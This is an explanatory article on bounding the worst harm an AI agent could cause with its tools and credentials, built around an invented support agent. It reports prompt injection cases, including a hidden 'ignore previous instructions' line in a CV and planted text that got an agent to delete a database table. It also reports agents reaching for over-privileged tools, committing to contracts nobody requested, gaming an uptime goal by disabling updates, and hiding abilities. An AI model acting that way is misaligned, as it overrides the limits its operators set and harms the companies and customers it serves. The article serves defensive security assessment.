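# Estimating the worst an AI agent could do with a given tool

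## What a tool gives an agent, and what "worst case" means

A worst-case estimate for an AI agent's tool is a judgement of how much harm could follow from giving the agent that tool. Companies now connect agents to email, databases, code and payments. Someone has to make the estimate before the tool goes live, because by the time anyone looks, it may be too late to recall a sent message or restore a deleted table. Most of the ideas behind the estimate come from computer security, where practitioners have asked since the 1970s what a program or an employee could do with their access.

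### Agents, tools and credentials

A language model by itself produces text, so without tools the user has to carry out whatever it suggests. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes people opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email as the model suggests each step. An agent is a model with software that takes over these manual steps. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus software that "equips the model with tools to take a range of discretionary actions". Much of the difficulty in estimating the worst case comes from this discretion, because an agent chooses its next action based on what it has just read, rather than following a path laid down by its developers as conventional software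 does.

A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call to read or change something. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment where its work runs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent. Isolation has to come from the environment and the controls around it.

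A tool that acts on another system uses a credential, which is a key, token or account that the other system recognises. Credentials often permit more than the job requires. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to pay for the renewal so that it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

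Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs that offer tools through MCP are called MCP servers. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), every tool has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that formally defines the inputs it accepts.

### An invented support agent

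The company in this example and its figures are invented. The company runs an agent that uses three tools to answer customers' questions, and it is considering adding a fourth.

| Tool | What it does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Returns the text of a support request | Strangers write the text |
| lookup_customer | Returns a customer's record | Any of 40,000 records, one per second |
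| save_draft | Stores a reply | A person reviews the reply and sends it |
| send_email (proposed) | Sends a message | Any recipient, no approval, up to 1,000 records in a message |

Staff review the agent's logs every 16 hours. The send_email tool is attractive because customers would get their answers immediately instead of waiting for a reviewer.

Suppose the company adds it, and a customer asks when her order will arrive. The harness has already fetched the list of tools from the MCP server, and it gives the model their names, descriptions and schemas along with the ticket. The model then writes a short piece of structured text that names send_email and fills in a recipient and a message. This text has no effect outside the model until the harness turns it into a request to the server. The server checks the inputs and the credential, then passes the message to the company's mail system,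 which sends the email. The server returns a result to the harness, which gives it to the model as more text, and the model chooses what to do next.

A person could step in before the request goes out. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that someone should always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the implementation to the application's developer, so an estimate cannot assume this check exists. The server has little information for judging the call. Since the July 2026 version, each call has been a single self-contained request that any instance of the server can handle (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The request contains the tool's name and inputs but no reliable explanation of why the model made it, so a helpful reply to the customer and a message that sends 1,000 records to a stranger differ only in their inputs.

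### Four sources of harm

The simplest source of harm is an honest mistake. The support agent might confuse two customers with the same surname and send one of them the other's record. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that models misread ambiguous tasks and fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible but made-up information.

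In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate uses hidden text to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next, with no inherent division between instructions and data. SQL injection was a similar weakness in databases, where text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can fix it because a database can keep commands and data separate. David C doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection in the same way.

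Untrusted content is text or data that an outsider may have written, such as every ticket the support agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

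Harm can also start with a malicious user whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions cover both tasks, so it does both, deleting logs that might have exposed the insider.

Finally, a model may pursue an aim that nobody gave it. The same agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. This is called specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies its goal as stated but defeats the goal's purpose. The agencies also report that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, for instance by hiding their abilities. NIST adds a related danger, the backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that somebody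 has deliberately planted in a model.

### Why the estimate can leave the cause open

Predicting which of these will strike a given agent is close to guesswork. A worst-case estimate can do without the prediction, because all of them act on the world through the same channel. Whatever has gone wrong inside the model, no email leaves until the harness sends a call and the server carries it out. The harm therefore cannot exceed what follows from the most damaging series of calls that the agent's tools, credentials and enforced limits allow. (What follows includes the reactions of other programs and people, which is why an agent's authority, meaning every effect it can cause, is wider than its direct permissions.)

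David C argues that the impact of prompt injection is the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools. The same reasoning applies to a confused model, because an attacker would deliberately look for the most damaging series of calls, and the model could at most make the same calls by accident. It also applies to backdoors and to causes nobody has thought of yet, so the estimate doesn't require a complete list of causes.

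The cause of the harm matters again when deciding which safeguards to count, because only those that work regardless of the cause should lower a worst-case figure. An instruction not to send records to strangers may prevent honest errors, but an injected instruction can override it. A box that asks the user to confirm each message may stop an injection but not a malicious user, who will click "yes". A limit that the server enforces, such as one record per second, holds in all these cases if the agent cannot change it. OpenAI likewise asks for controls that remain effective if the agent is mistaken, manipulated or misaligned.

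An estimate based on a capable attacker will overstate the harm an honest mistake is likely to do, which can make a useful tool look worse than it would prove in practice. But an attacker is a plausible assumption for a company whose agent reads strangers' messages all day.

### Three quantities

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for comparing deployments. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The support agent's reachable surface now includes the tickets, the 40,000 records and the store of drafts. Adding send_email extends it to every email address.

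The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible with enforced controls in place. OpenAI describes it as harm "still possible" on one page and as the "plausible scope and severity" of harm on the next. "Possible" is the better word because a worst-case estimate should include unlikely outcomes, which an assessor might leave out if asked only for plausible ones.

The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious thing the agent can finish doing before a person or system independent of it has to make a further decision. If the agent answers customers with save_draft, it can only store a draft, and a reviewer decides whether to send it. With send_email, the agent can keep delivering messages for as long as nobody looks at the logs.

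However, human review of an agent's output does not remove every risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent similar to the support agent summarises customers' cases and drafts responses, and a person approves each response before it goes out. This limits what the agent can send in those responses, but the agent has still read sensitive records and could still disclose them through any other path it is permitted to use.

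### Worst case, expected loss and the record so far

Expected loss is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The worst case is the largest harm among those outcomes, however unlikely. Harm observed so far comes from a sample of outcomes for one agent under past conditions.

A better model can reduce the expected loss without changing the worst case. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a general test of prompt injection, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They did not succeed in any of 129 browser scenarios. If the invented company moved its agent from the older model to the newer one, its expected loss from injection might well fall by more than half, but its worst case would stay the same because send_email would still accept any recipient and up to 1,000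 records.

A clean record is even weaker evidence of the worst an agent could do. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes an agent the company built to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents. The worst outcome his team could think of was a few mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted chat channel. In November 2025 the team replaced only the underlying model with a newer one. During an incident, the agent then found the cause of the fault and, since no human had arrived, asked another agent with access to the code to write a repair. A person reviewed the repair before it went live, and no harm resulted. The chat tool had always allowed such a request, but the earlier model had never made one, so months of its logs could not have revealed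 the possibility.

Clinton would object to any rule that let the worst case alone decide. Almost every useful tool has an ugly worst case, and he argues that when security staff refuse too much, employees connect agents without telling them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors are more cautious, but they also advise classifying an agent's actions by likelihood and reversibility as well as impact. They want organisations to assume for now that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment ahead of efficiency. That seems the right order while the probabilities change with every new model, since the worst case changes only when someone alters the tools, the limits or the systems around them, or notices a path that was there from the start.

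### What an estimate has to state

"The worst this agent could do" is undefined until the assessor fixes a few assumptions, including who directs the agent. An outsider who can only write tickets starts with less knowledge of the company than an employee does, but may be able to try as often as he likes.

An injection success rate is of little use to an assessor without its setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's measurements for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer ones have since replaced. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. These later figures can't be calculated from the first by treating each attempt as an independent draw at 17.8%, because that would make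 success within 200 attempts almost certain. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

A worst-case estimate also needs to state how much time the agent has and how many copies of it are running. At one record per second, lookup_customer returns 3,600 records in an hour and all 40,000 in a little over eleven hours, which is less than the 16 hours between log reviews. If the company ran four copies of the agent and the limit applied to each copy separately, they could finish in under three hours. Tool descriptions tend to leave out whether a limit applies to each copy or to the shared credential.

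The last assumption is which safeguards count. The estimate for the support agent assumes that an outsider who writes tickets has full control of one copy of the agent for the 16 hours between log reviews. It counts the limits in the table and the reviewer who checks drafts from save_draft, but not the model's own resistance to injection or the prohibitions in the agent's instructions.

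## Listing what the tool and its credential allow

An outsider who takes full control of the support agent can still make only the calls its tools accept, with the access their credentials grant. The estimate therefore starts by listing those calls and that access. The list covers only direct effects, because harm caused through other programs and people needs to be assessed separately.

### What goes into the inventory

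For each tool, the assessor works through six steps:

1. List every operation, including those the tool's name doesn't suggest. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of email summarisers that can also delete and send messages.
2. For each input, record the widest range of values that the server accepts, rather than the values a well-behaved agent would supply.
3. Find the credential behind the tool and record everything it permits. This includes operations that the tool doesn't offer, because a flaw in the server or a later update could bring them within reach.
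4. Record side effects, such as stored copies, log entries and notifications.
5. For each effect, record whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly.
6. Name everyone who can change the tool, its server or its credential after the company has approved it.

The credential takes the most work to trace. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. When the support agent sends an email, the mail system checks the MCP server's credential but cannot detect that a stranger's ticket prompted the message.

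For the invented company, the completed entry looks like this:

| Item | send_email |
|---|---|
| Operation | Sends a message, with no approval |
| Recipient | Any email address |
| Message | Any text, with up to 1,000 customer records |
| Number of calls | No limit |
| Credential | The support team's mail account, for sending only |
| Side effects | A copy stays in the account's sent folder |
| Undo | Impossible once another mail system has accepted the message |
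| Who can change it | The developers who maintain the MCP server, and the mail administrators |

If the developers had reused an administrator's mail account, the credential row would also include reading and deleting staff email, even though send_email offers neither.

### Why the tool's description is weak evidence

An inventory copied from the tools' descriptions may be incomplete or wrong. Developers write those descriptions to help a model choose between tools, and MCP has no built-in way to check them against the code.

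Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked whether tools' descriptions matched their code in 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program gathered the code behind each tool, and a language model compared it with the description twice, once prompted to confirm a match and once to look for a mismatch. A third prompt settled any disagreement. Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. The program flagged a mismatch in 1,907 of the other 17,030, or 11.2%, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

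The true share is probably somewhat higher. The researchers checked 400 results by hand, half flagged and half passed, and found eight false alarms and five misses. The program had passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so each miss in the sample represents more tools than each false alarm does. Applying both error rates to the full set gives around 13%.

The most common mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that promised more than the code delivered, which would lead an assessor to overestimate the harm. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter. The paper's example is a weather tool that also saves the user's query, updates a profile and reports to an analytics service. If send_email also reported each message to an outside service, it would disclose customers' data even when the agent made no mistakes.

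An accurate description can also go out of date. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry and found that 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier. Many of these changes may just be rewording, but 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name, so whoever runs the new host now receives the calls. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool itself has changed.

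Approving only a particular version of a tool on a remote server doesn't guarantee that its behavior will stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same test calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, seven tools consistently returned results that differed from the originals, although every recorded version number stayed the same. The different results were not necessarily more harmful.

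### Reading the code, reading the policy and running the tool

Reading the code can expose behaviour that a test would never trigger. However, it takes time and skill, and a remote server may be running something other than the published code.

Automated scanners are faster, but their coverage is uneven. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested a code scanner and a sandbox on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The scanner, which searches for risky patterns, flagged the two servers written in Python but missed the seven in JavaScript, which it could not analyse. The sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, flagged all nine. In it, a program sent malicious inputs to each server while a monitor recorded the server's file access, network connections and calls to the operating system.

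That result is less impressive than it sounds because every server in the test was vulnerable, so the monitor could not have raised a false alarm. Five of the JavaScript servers also received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, despite having different flaws. The monitor may have been reacting to something they had in common, such as the way they start up.

If a tool does something harmful in a sandbox run, the assessor has a lower bound on the worst it could do. A clean run proves much less, because harmful code may run only with an input or on a date that the test didn't include.

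A credential's policy sets out what the credential permits, so it gives an upper bound on what the tool can do to the system that checks the credential. If a database account has no permission to delete tables, a tool using that account cannot delete them, even if its code is faulty or malicious. But the policy doesn't limit effects that don't need the credential, such as a server sending copies of its data elsewhere. It makes sense to read the policy first, then use the code and the sandbox to look for effects the policy doesn't cover.

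### Checking every possible request at once

A short access policy can allow far more than its author intended, and nobody can test every possible request one by one. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool Amazon built to analyse access policies in its cloud service, AWS.

An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. Each request has a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource. AWS grants a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova translates the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy grants.

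In one of the paper's examples, a university policy lets everyone read every file in a course folder, except that students can't read the exam answers. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

Y = (*a* is "read" and *r* is in the course folder) and not (*p* is "students" and *a* is "read" and *r* is the answer file)

A good way to check this policy, Y, is to compare it with a second policy, X, that sets out the most access anyone should have: students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read the exam and the answers. Zelkova uses a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that there are none, to look for a request that Y allows but X does not. Here it finds one, because Y lets a stranger read the class roster. Someone who tested Y only by requesting the answers as a student might miss this, because that request is correctly refused. If the solver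 had proved that no such request existed, the proof would have covered every possible request, including requests for files that nobody had yet created.

Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the policy contains something it can't handle or the solver runs out of time. A worst-case estimate should count "unknown" as access allowed.

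AWS customers can run similar checks themselves. One, listed in AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, tests whether an updated policy allows any access that the old one did not. An assessor needs to know nearly the same thing when a company widens an existing credential to support a new tool. IAM Access Analyzer also separately monitors access from outside an organisation, but AWS notes that this monitoring covers only resources in the region where the customer has enabled it and can occasionally take up to 24 hours to pick up a changed policy.

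Zelkova also analyses one policy at a time, while AWS often applies several to the same request. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of a user role called Ace that tries to read another account's photo store. The store's policy grants access to Ace's account but doesn't name Ace, and Ace's own policy permits reading the store. The store's policy, analysed alone, appears not to give Ace access, but AWS grants the request because Ace's account can pass its access on. The researchers built a successor to Zelkova that models this delegation, and its results matched those of AWS's authorization engine on all of roughly 1,500 test cases.

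Even a perfect model of the policies would leave out much of the support agent's worst case. It might be used to prove that the credential behind lookup_customer can read customer records and nothing else. But the proof would cover each request separately, so it would be the same whether the agent read one record or all 40,000, and it would not show where the records went next.

### How much unnecessary access tools have

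Developers routinely ask for more access than their tools use. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to databases. They classified both the privileges that developers request in their setup instructions and the operations in the code as reading, writing or administration. For 207 servers (81.5%), the developers requested a higher class than the code needed. For 47 servers, they asked for root, superuser or all privileges, though 31 of these servers contained only commands to read and insert data. One developer recommended a superuser account for a server that reads three tables of metadata.

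To demonstrate the danger, the researchers gave a reporting server an administrator's credential. Planted text led the agent's workflow to choose an administrative operation, and the database deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The log recorded the deletion under a valid account, as it would an administrator's own work.

The 81.5% figure is based on developers' instructions, not actual installations, and a careful administrator may grant less access than the developer requests. The comparison also leaves out queries created only while the server is running, so some servers may need more access than their code suggests, though the requests for superuser accounts are harder to justify.

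Ordinary programs are also often given more permissions than they need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined serverless applications, programs that a cloud provider runs on demand, and found 538,390 granted permissions where 1,896 would have been enough. Wildcards, which grant every action that matches a pattern, inflate that total, but even the median application had nine permissions and needed one. An ordinary program may leave its extra permissions unused for years, but when an agent reads untrusted content, an outsider can try to steer it into using them.

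### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Agents also use excess privilege when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task had three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete it. For instance, an agent asked to change an employee's manager could use the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database. They made the lower-privilege tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns.

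Six of the models used a higher-privilege tool prematurely in more than 30% of tasks. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The problem got worse after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in five tasks, in another 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in 35 more after trying two.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce premature high-privilege use. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of premature high-privilege use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at this problem worked better, though Qwen3-8B's rate was still 27%.

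Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 tasks on eight models to test a simple remedy, a label in each tool's description giving its privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to prefer the least privilege, alone and with the labels. As a control, they replaced the labels with irrelevant response times, which didn't reduce premature use on any model.

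The labels cut premature use on Qwen3.5-397B from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the original measure doesn't count use of a higher-privilege tool as premature once the agent has tried each lower-privilege tool, even though every one of them would have worked on a second attempt. Many agents with labels tried all three lower-privilege tools before using a higher-privilege one. The next table therefore shows the share of tasks in which the five larger models used a higher-privilege tool at any point.

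| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Kimi K2.5 had a rate of only 18.0% without help by the original measure. Claude's low figures partly reflect a tendency to stop, since it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without help.

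Labels and instructions are easy to add and seem worth having, but they belong in an estimate of expected loss, not of the worst case. An agent under an outsider's control can ignore both, so as long as the agent has access to the most powerful tool, the inventory has to list everything that tool can do.

### Tools whose operations nobody can list

A shell takes a line of text and runs it as a command, which can start any program on the machine. A code-execution tool is just as open-ended. A browser can operate any website it can reach, including sites that don't exist yet. For such tools, the first two steps of the inventory don't narrow down what an agent could do.

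Tools for running shell commands are common. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 687 instances across 640 internet-facing MCP servers, all available without a credential. An attacker can use these tools directly, without manipulating an agent.

An assessor can list the tables that a database account lets an agent read or change, even though nobody can list every query the agent might write with a general database tool. For a shell or browser, the assessor can similarly list what the surrounding environment lets the agent reach.

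The list should start with the tool's environment, which covers the operating-system account it runs under, the files it can read or change, the installed programs, and whether changes persist after the task ends. It should then cover network routes, including those to internal systems that trust any machine on the same network. An open route to the internet is enough to send data out, even without a credential. Routes matter for more specialised tools too. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found network functions in 1,438 of the 2,562 MCP applications they analysed.

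The last list, credentials within reach, is the easiest to leave incomplete. Credentials may be in configuration files, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs) or a browser that is still logged in to several sites. Each credential needs its own entry listing everything its policy permits, because the agent can use it without going through the tool that was meant to hold it.

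Suppose the invented company also considered giving its support agent a shell on the machine that runs the MCP server, under an account that can read the server's configuration. The agent could copy the mail and database credentials from the configuration and contact both systems directly. If only the server's code enforces the limits of one record per second and 1,000 records per message, the agent could bypass both without any change to lookup_customer or send_email. The assessor would have to replace both figures with whatever limits the database and mail system enforce themselves.

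The assessor can check these lists from inside the environment by searching for keys and attempting connections under the agent's account. A successful connection proves that a route is open. To show that the other routes are closed, the assessor has to read the firewall's rules and assume that the agent cannot break out of the environment through an undiscovered flaw. The assessor should record that assumption in the inventory, next to the limits that depend on it.

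## Direct permission and indirect authority

The inventory for send_email records what the agent may do directly. An estimate must also cover what other programs and people do in response. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines a program's permissions as the actions it may perform on objects it can access itself, and its authority as every effect it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

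In their example, Alice has permission to read /etc/passwd, the file that lists a Unix system's user accounts, and Bob does not. But if Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has authority to read the file, even though the operating system would not let him open it. Bob's authority depends on both Alice's permissions and her behaviour, so he loses it if she stops sending copies, even if no permission changes.

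The support agent is already in a position like Bob's. It has no permission to send email, but through save_draft it has authority to send any message the reviewer would approve. With send_email, it would have permission to send any message.

In *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list discussion that David Nicol started, Alan Karp gives an example of what a permissions check can miss. A web server shows the contents of a site's home page file to every visitor, so any secret stored there would be exposed, even though only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file. Karp adds that authority changes whenever the program being called changes its behaviour, even if permissions stay the same. An update to an MCP server can therefore widen an agent's authority without changing any credentials.

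### Why cp needs more access than cat

The way a program refers to a resource affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file:

- cp foo.txt bar.txt
- cat < foo.txt > bar.txt

The cp program receives two names as text and has to open the files itself. Since the user might name any file, cp needs access to every file the user can read or write. In the second command, the shell opens both files first and passes cat the open files. Those two files are all the access cat needs for the job. (Unix gives cat the user's full access anyway, so this only shows how little it could manage with.)

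Like cp, the support agent's tools take the names of resources as text. The agent can enter any customer or email address, so the credential behind lookup_customer has to cover all 40,000 records, and the mail account behind send_email has to be able to write to anyone. Better instructions for the agent would not reduce the access either tool needs. An assessor can find such tools by checking the inventory for inputs that let the agent name any resource.

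### Capabilities and reachability

Capability-based security gives programs access through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and grant access to it. A program without a reference to a file therefore has no way to ask for it. The idea goes back to a design Dennis and Van Horn published in 1966.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), lists the ways a program can come to hold a reference to an object. The program may have had the reference from the start, received it from its creator, or created the object itself. Otherwise, another program that already has access to both the recipient and the object has to pass the reference on. Miller and Shapiro summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of programs, none can ever form between them.

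The assessor can then answer the worst-case question with a graph that has a point for each program or resource and an arrow for each reference. If no chain of arrows connects the agent to the payroll system, the agent can't affect payroll, however hostile or clever it is. This argument doesn't cover covert channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of operations.

Few companies' systems meet the conditions for this argument, because a password or API key is ordinary text. Miller treats text and numbers, including private keys, as data that anyone who learns or guesses them can use. An agent that reads a key in a log file gains a connection that was missing from the graph. For an ordinary system, the assessor therefore has to add an arrow for every credential the agent can reach.

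Even a complete graph shows only the outer limit of an agent's authority. In the 2026 discussion, Miller complained that specialists still confuse authority with reachability. For example, a route from Bob to the password file exists whether or not Alice is willing to copy the file for him.

### The confused deputy

The best-known failure of this kind happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

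Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, which also held the company's billing information. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX so that it could record statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user learned the billing file's name and supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

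Hardy goes through the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory. A rule protecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program choose between its own access and the user's, but some programs needed more than two sources of access.

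Hardy argues that the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using for each file. If the system had used capabilities, the user would have passed the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file could not have passed a reference to it.

The support agent also acts for two parties, the company and the customer. Suppose a stranger submits a ticket asking the agent to send an order history to a new address. The stranger has no permission to use the customer database or the company's mail account. But the agent looks up the customer and sends the message with the company's credentials, and both systems accept them. If the stranger gave another customer's name, he receives that customer's history. The agent is a riskier deputy than the compiler because the writer of a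 ticket can try to change the agent's task altogether, while the compiler would only ever write debugging output to the file.

Capabilities would reduce this problem but not remove it. Koepe's (2019) survey of the field, *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, cites a proof that capabilities cannot prevent every such attack. If each ticket gave the agent references to only one customer's record and reply address, an injected instruction could still make the agent misuse either one.

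### Two bounds on authority

It is usually impossible to calculate a program's exact future authority, because that authority depends on everything every connected program might do. Miller and Shapiro describe two conservative approximations.

An arrangement-only bound uses just the permissions and assumes that each program may do anything they allow. It can give only two answers, "no" and "maybe". A partially behavioural bound also uses what the assessor knows about how some components behave. Miller calls these components the reliance set. With EA for the exact eventual authority, BA for the partially behavioural bound and TA for the arrangement-only bound, each set contains the one before it:

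EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If an effect is missing from either of the larger sets, it is also missing from EA, so either set can reliably rule an effect out. TA is easy to calculate but so large that relying on it would mean rejecting many acceptable systems. BA takes more work to calculate but excludes more effects. Bounds on permissions alone are unsafe because they miss indirect effects like the web server's.

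The support agent currently lacks send_email, but it can copy a customer's record into a draft, and the reviewer can send that draft to a stranger. Based on the arrangement alone, the answer to whether a stranger could receive another customer's record is therefore "maybe". If the company relies on the reviewer to reject any such draft, the answer becomes "no". The estimate for the support agent relies on the reviewer and the limits enforced by the tools, so it is a partially behavioural bound with those components as its reliance set. Adding send_email would let the agent send a record without going through the reviewer.

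Miller and Shapiro's example of a component worth relying on is the Caretaker, a wrapper that Redell described in 1974. Alice wants to let Bob use a program called Carol and be able to withdraw his access later. She gives him a reference to the Caretaker, which forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. An arrangement-only bound must allow for the possibility that the Caretaker gives Bob its own reference to Carol, even though reading its few lines of code shows that it never does.

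Even with this wrapper, Carol might reply to a message with a reference to herself, and Bob could then keep using her after Alice had switched the Caretaker off. Alice therefore also has to rely on Carol's behaviour.

The limit of one record per second in lookup_customer is the same kind of wrapper. It belongs in the reliance set only while every route to the database goes through the server's code, so it would no longer belong there if the agent also had a shell.

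### Definitions from 2016

Miller's thesis defined these terms informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, which Miller co-wrote, gave them formal definitions based on a small programming language. According to Koepe's restatement, an object's current authority, CA, is the set of objects whose contents might change as a result of a call it can make. Its eventual authority combines CA across every state that the program could reach:

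EA(P, σ, o) = ⋃ CA(σ′, o) ∩ dom(σ), for every σ′ in EW(P, σ)

Here P is the program, σ is its current state and o is the object in question. EW(P, σ) is the set of states that P can reach from σ, and dom(σ) restricts the answer to objects that exist now. The behavioural bound replaces EW with the states that B, a description of the program's behaviour, allows. A third version uses every state that any program in the language could reach.

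The behavioural bound is valid only if B allows every step that P can actually take. Otherwise, the bound may leave out a real effect.

Koepe illustrates the definitions with a counter. One object holds a reference to the counter and increases it, so it has both permission and authority. Another can only ask the first to do so, which gives it authority without permission. A third holds a reference but its code never uses it, which Koepe counts as permission without authority. But Miller maintained in the 2026 discussion that permission never exceeds authority. His view suits agents better, because an outsider who controls an agent can make it use any reference it holds.

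Current authority is defined in terms of changes, so it does not fit leaks well. Reading a customer's record does not change the database. The leak appears only as a change where the information is received, so the assessor still has to ask what information arrived there.

### Can a model's refusals count?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions planted in what they read. If that training is reliable, an assessor could add it to the reliance set and estimate a much lower worst case.

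There is a reasonable argument for counting the model's refusals in the estimate. Miller and Shapiro ask only that Alice have some confidence in how a component behaves, not that she prove it. The support agent's estimate already relies on a human reviewer, who gets tired and can be fooled. A bound that ignores refusals is the same for a model that resists nearly every attack as for one that follows the instructions in every ticket, which seems to discard useful evidence.

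A behavioural bound needs a description of the model's behaviour that has no exceptions. A description such as "This model never sends records to strangers" would lower the worst case, but attackers got past every model in He and Zharmagambetov's competition, and one success is enough to produce the worst case.

A perfect test score would not rule out successful attacks either. Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. This estimate assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but attackers will look for ones that don't.

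Fixed wrapper code is different because an assessor can check what it does with every possible message. For example, nothing Bob writes can make the Caretaker forward a message after Alice has switched it off. Whether a model refuses depends partly on the text of the message, which the attacker writes. A developer may also replace the model, as Anthropic did with its incident-response agent.

The comparison with the reviewer is harder to dismiss, because a ticket can influence the reviewer only through the draft, and an outsider who has taken over the agent still needs a separate person's approval. But the reviewer can make mistakes, so the estimate should list the reviewer as an assumption and include a second figure for a reviewer who approves everything.

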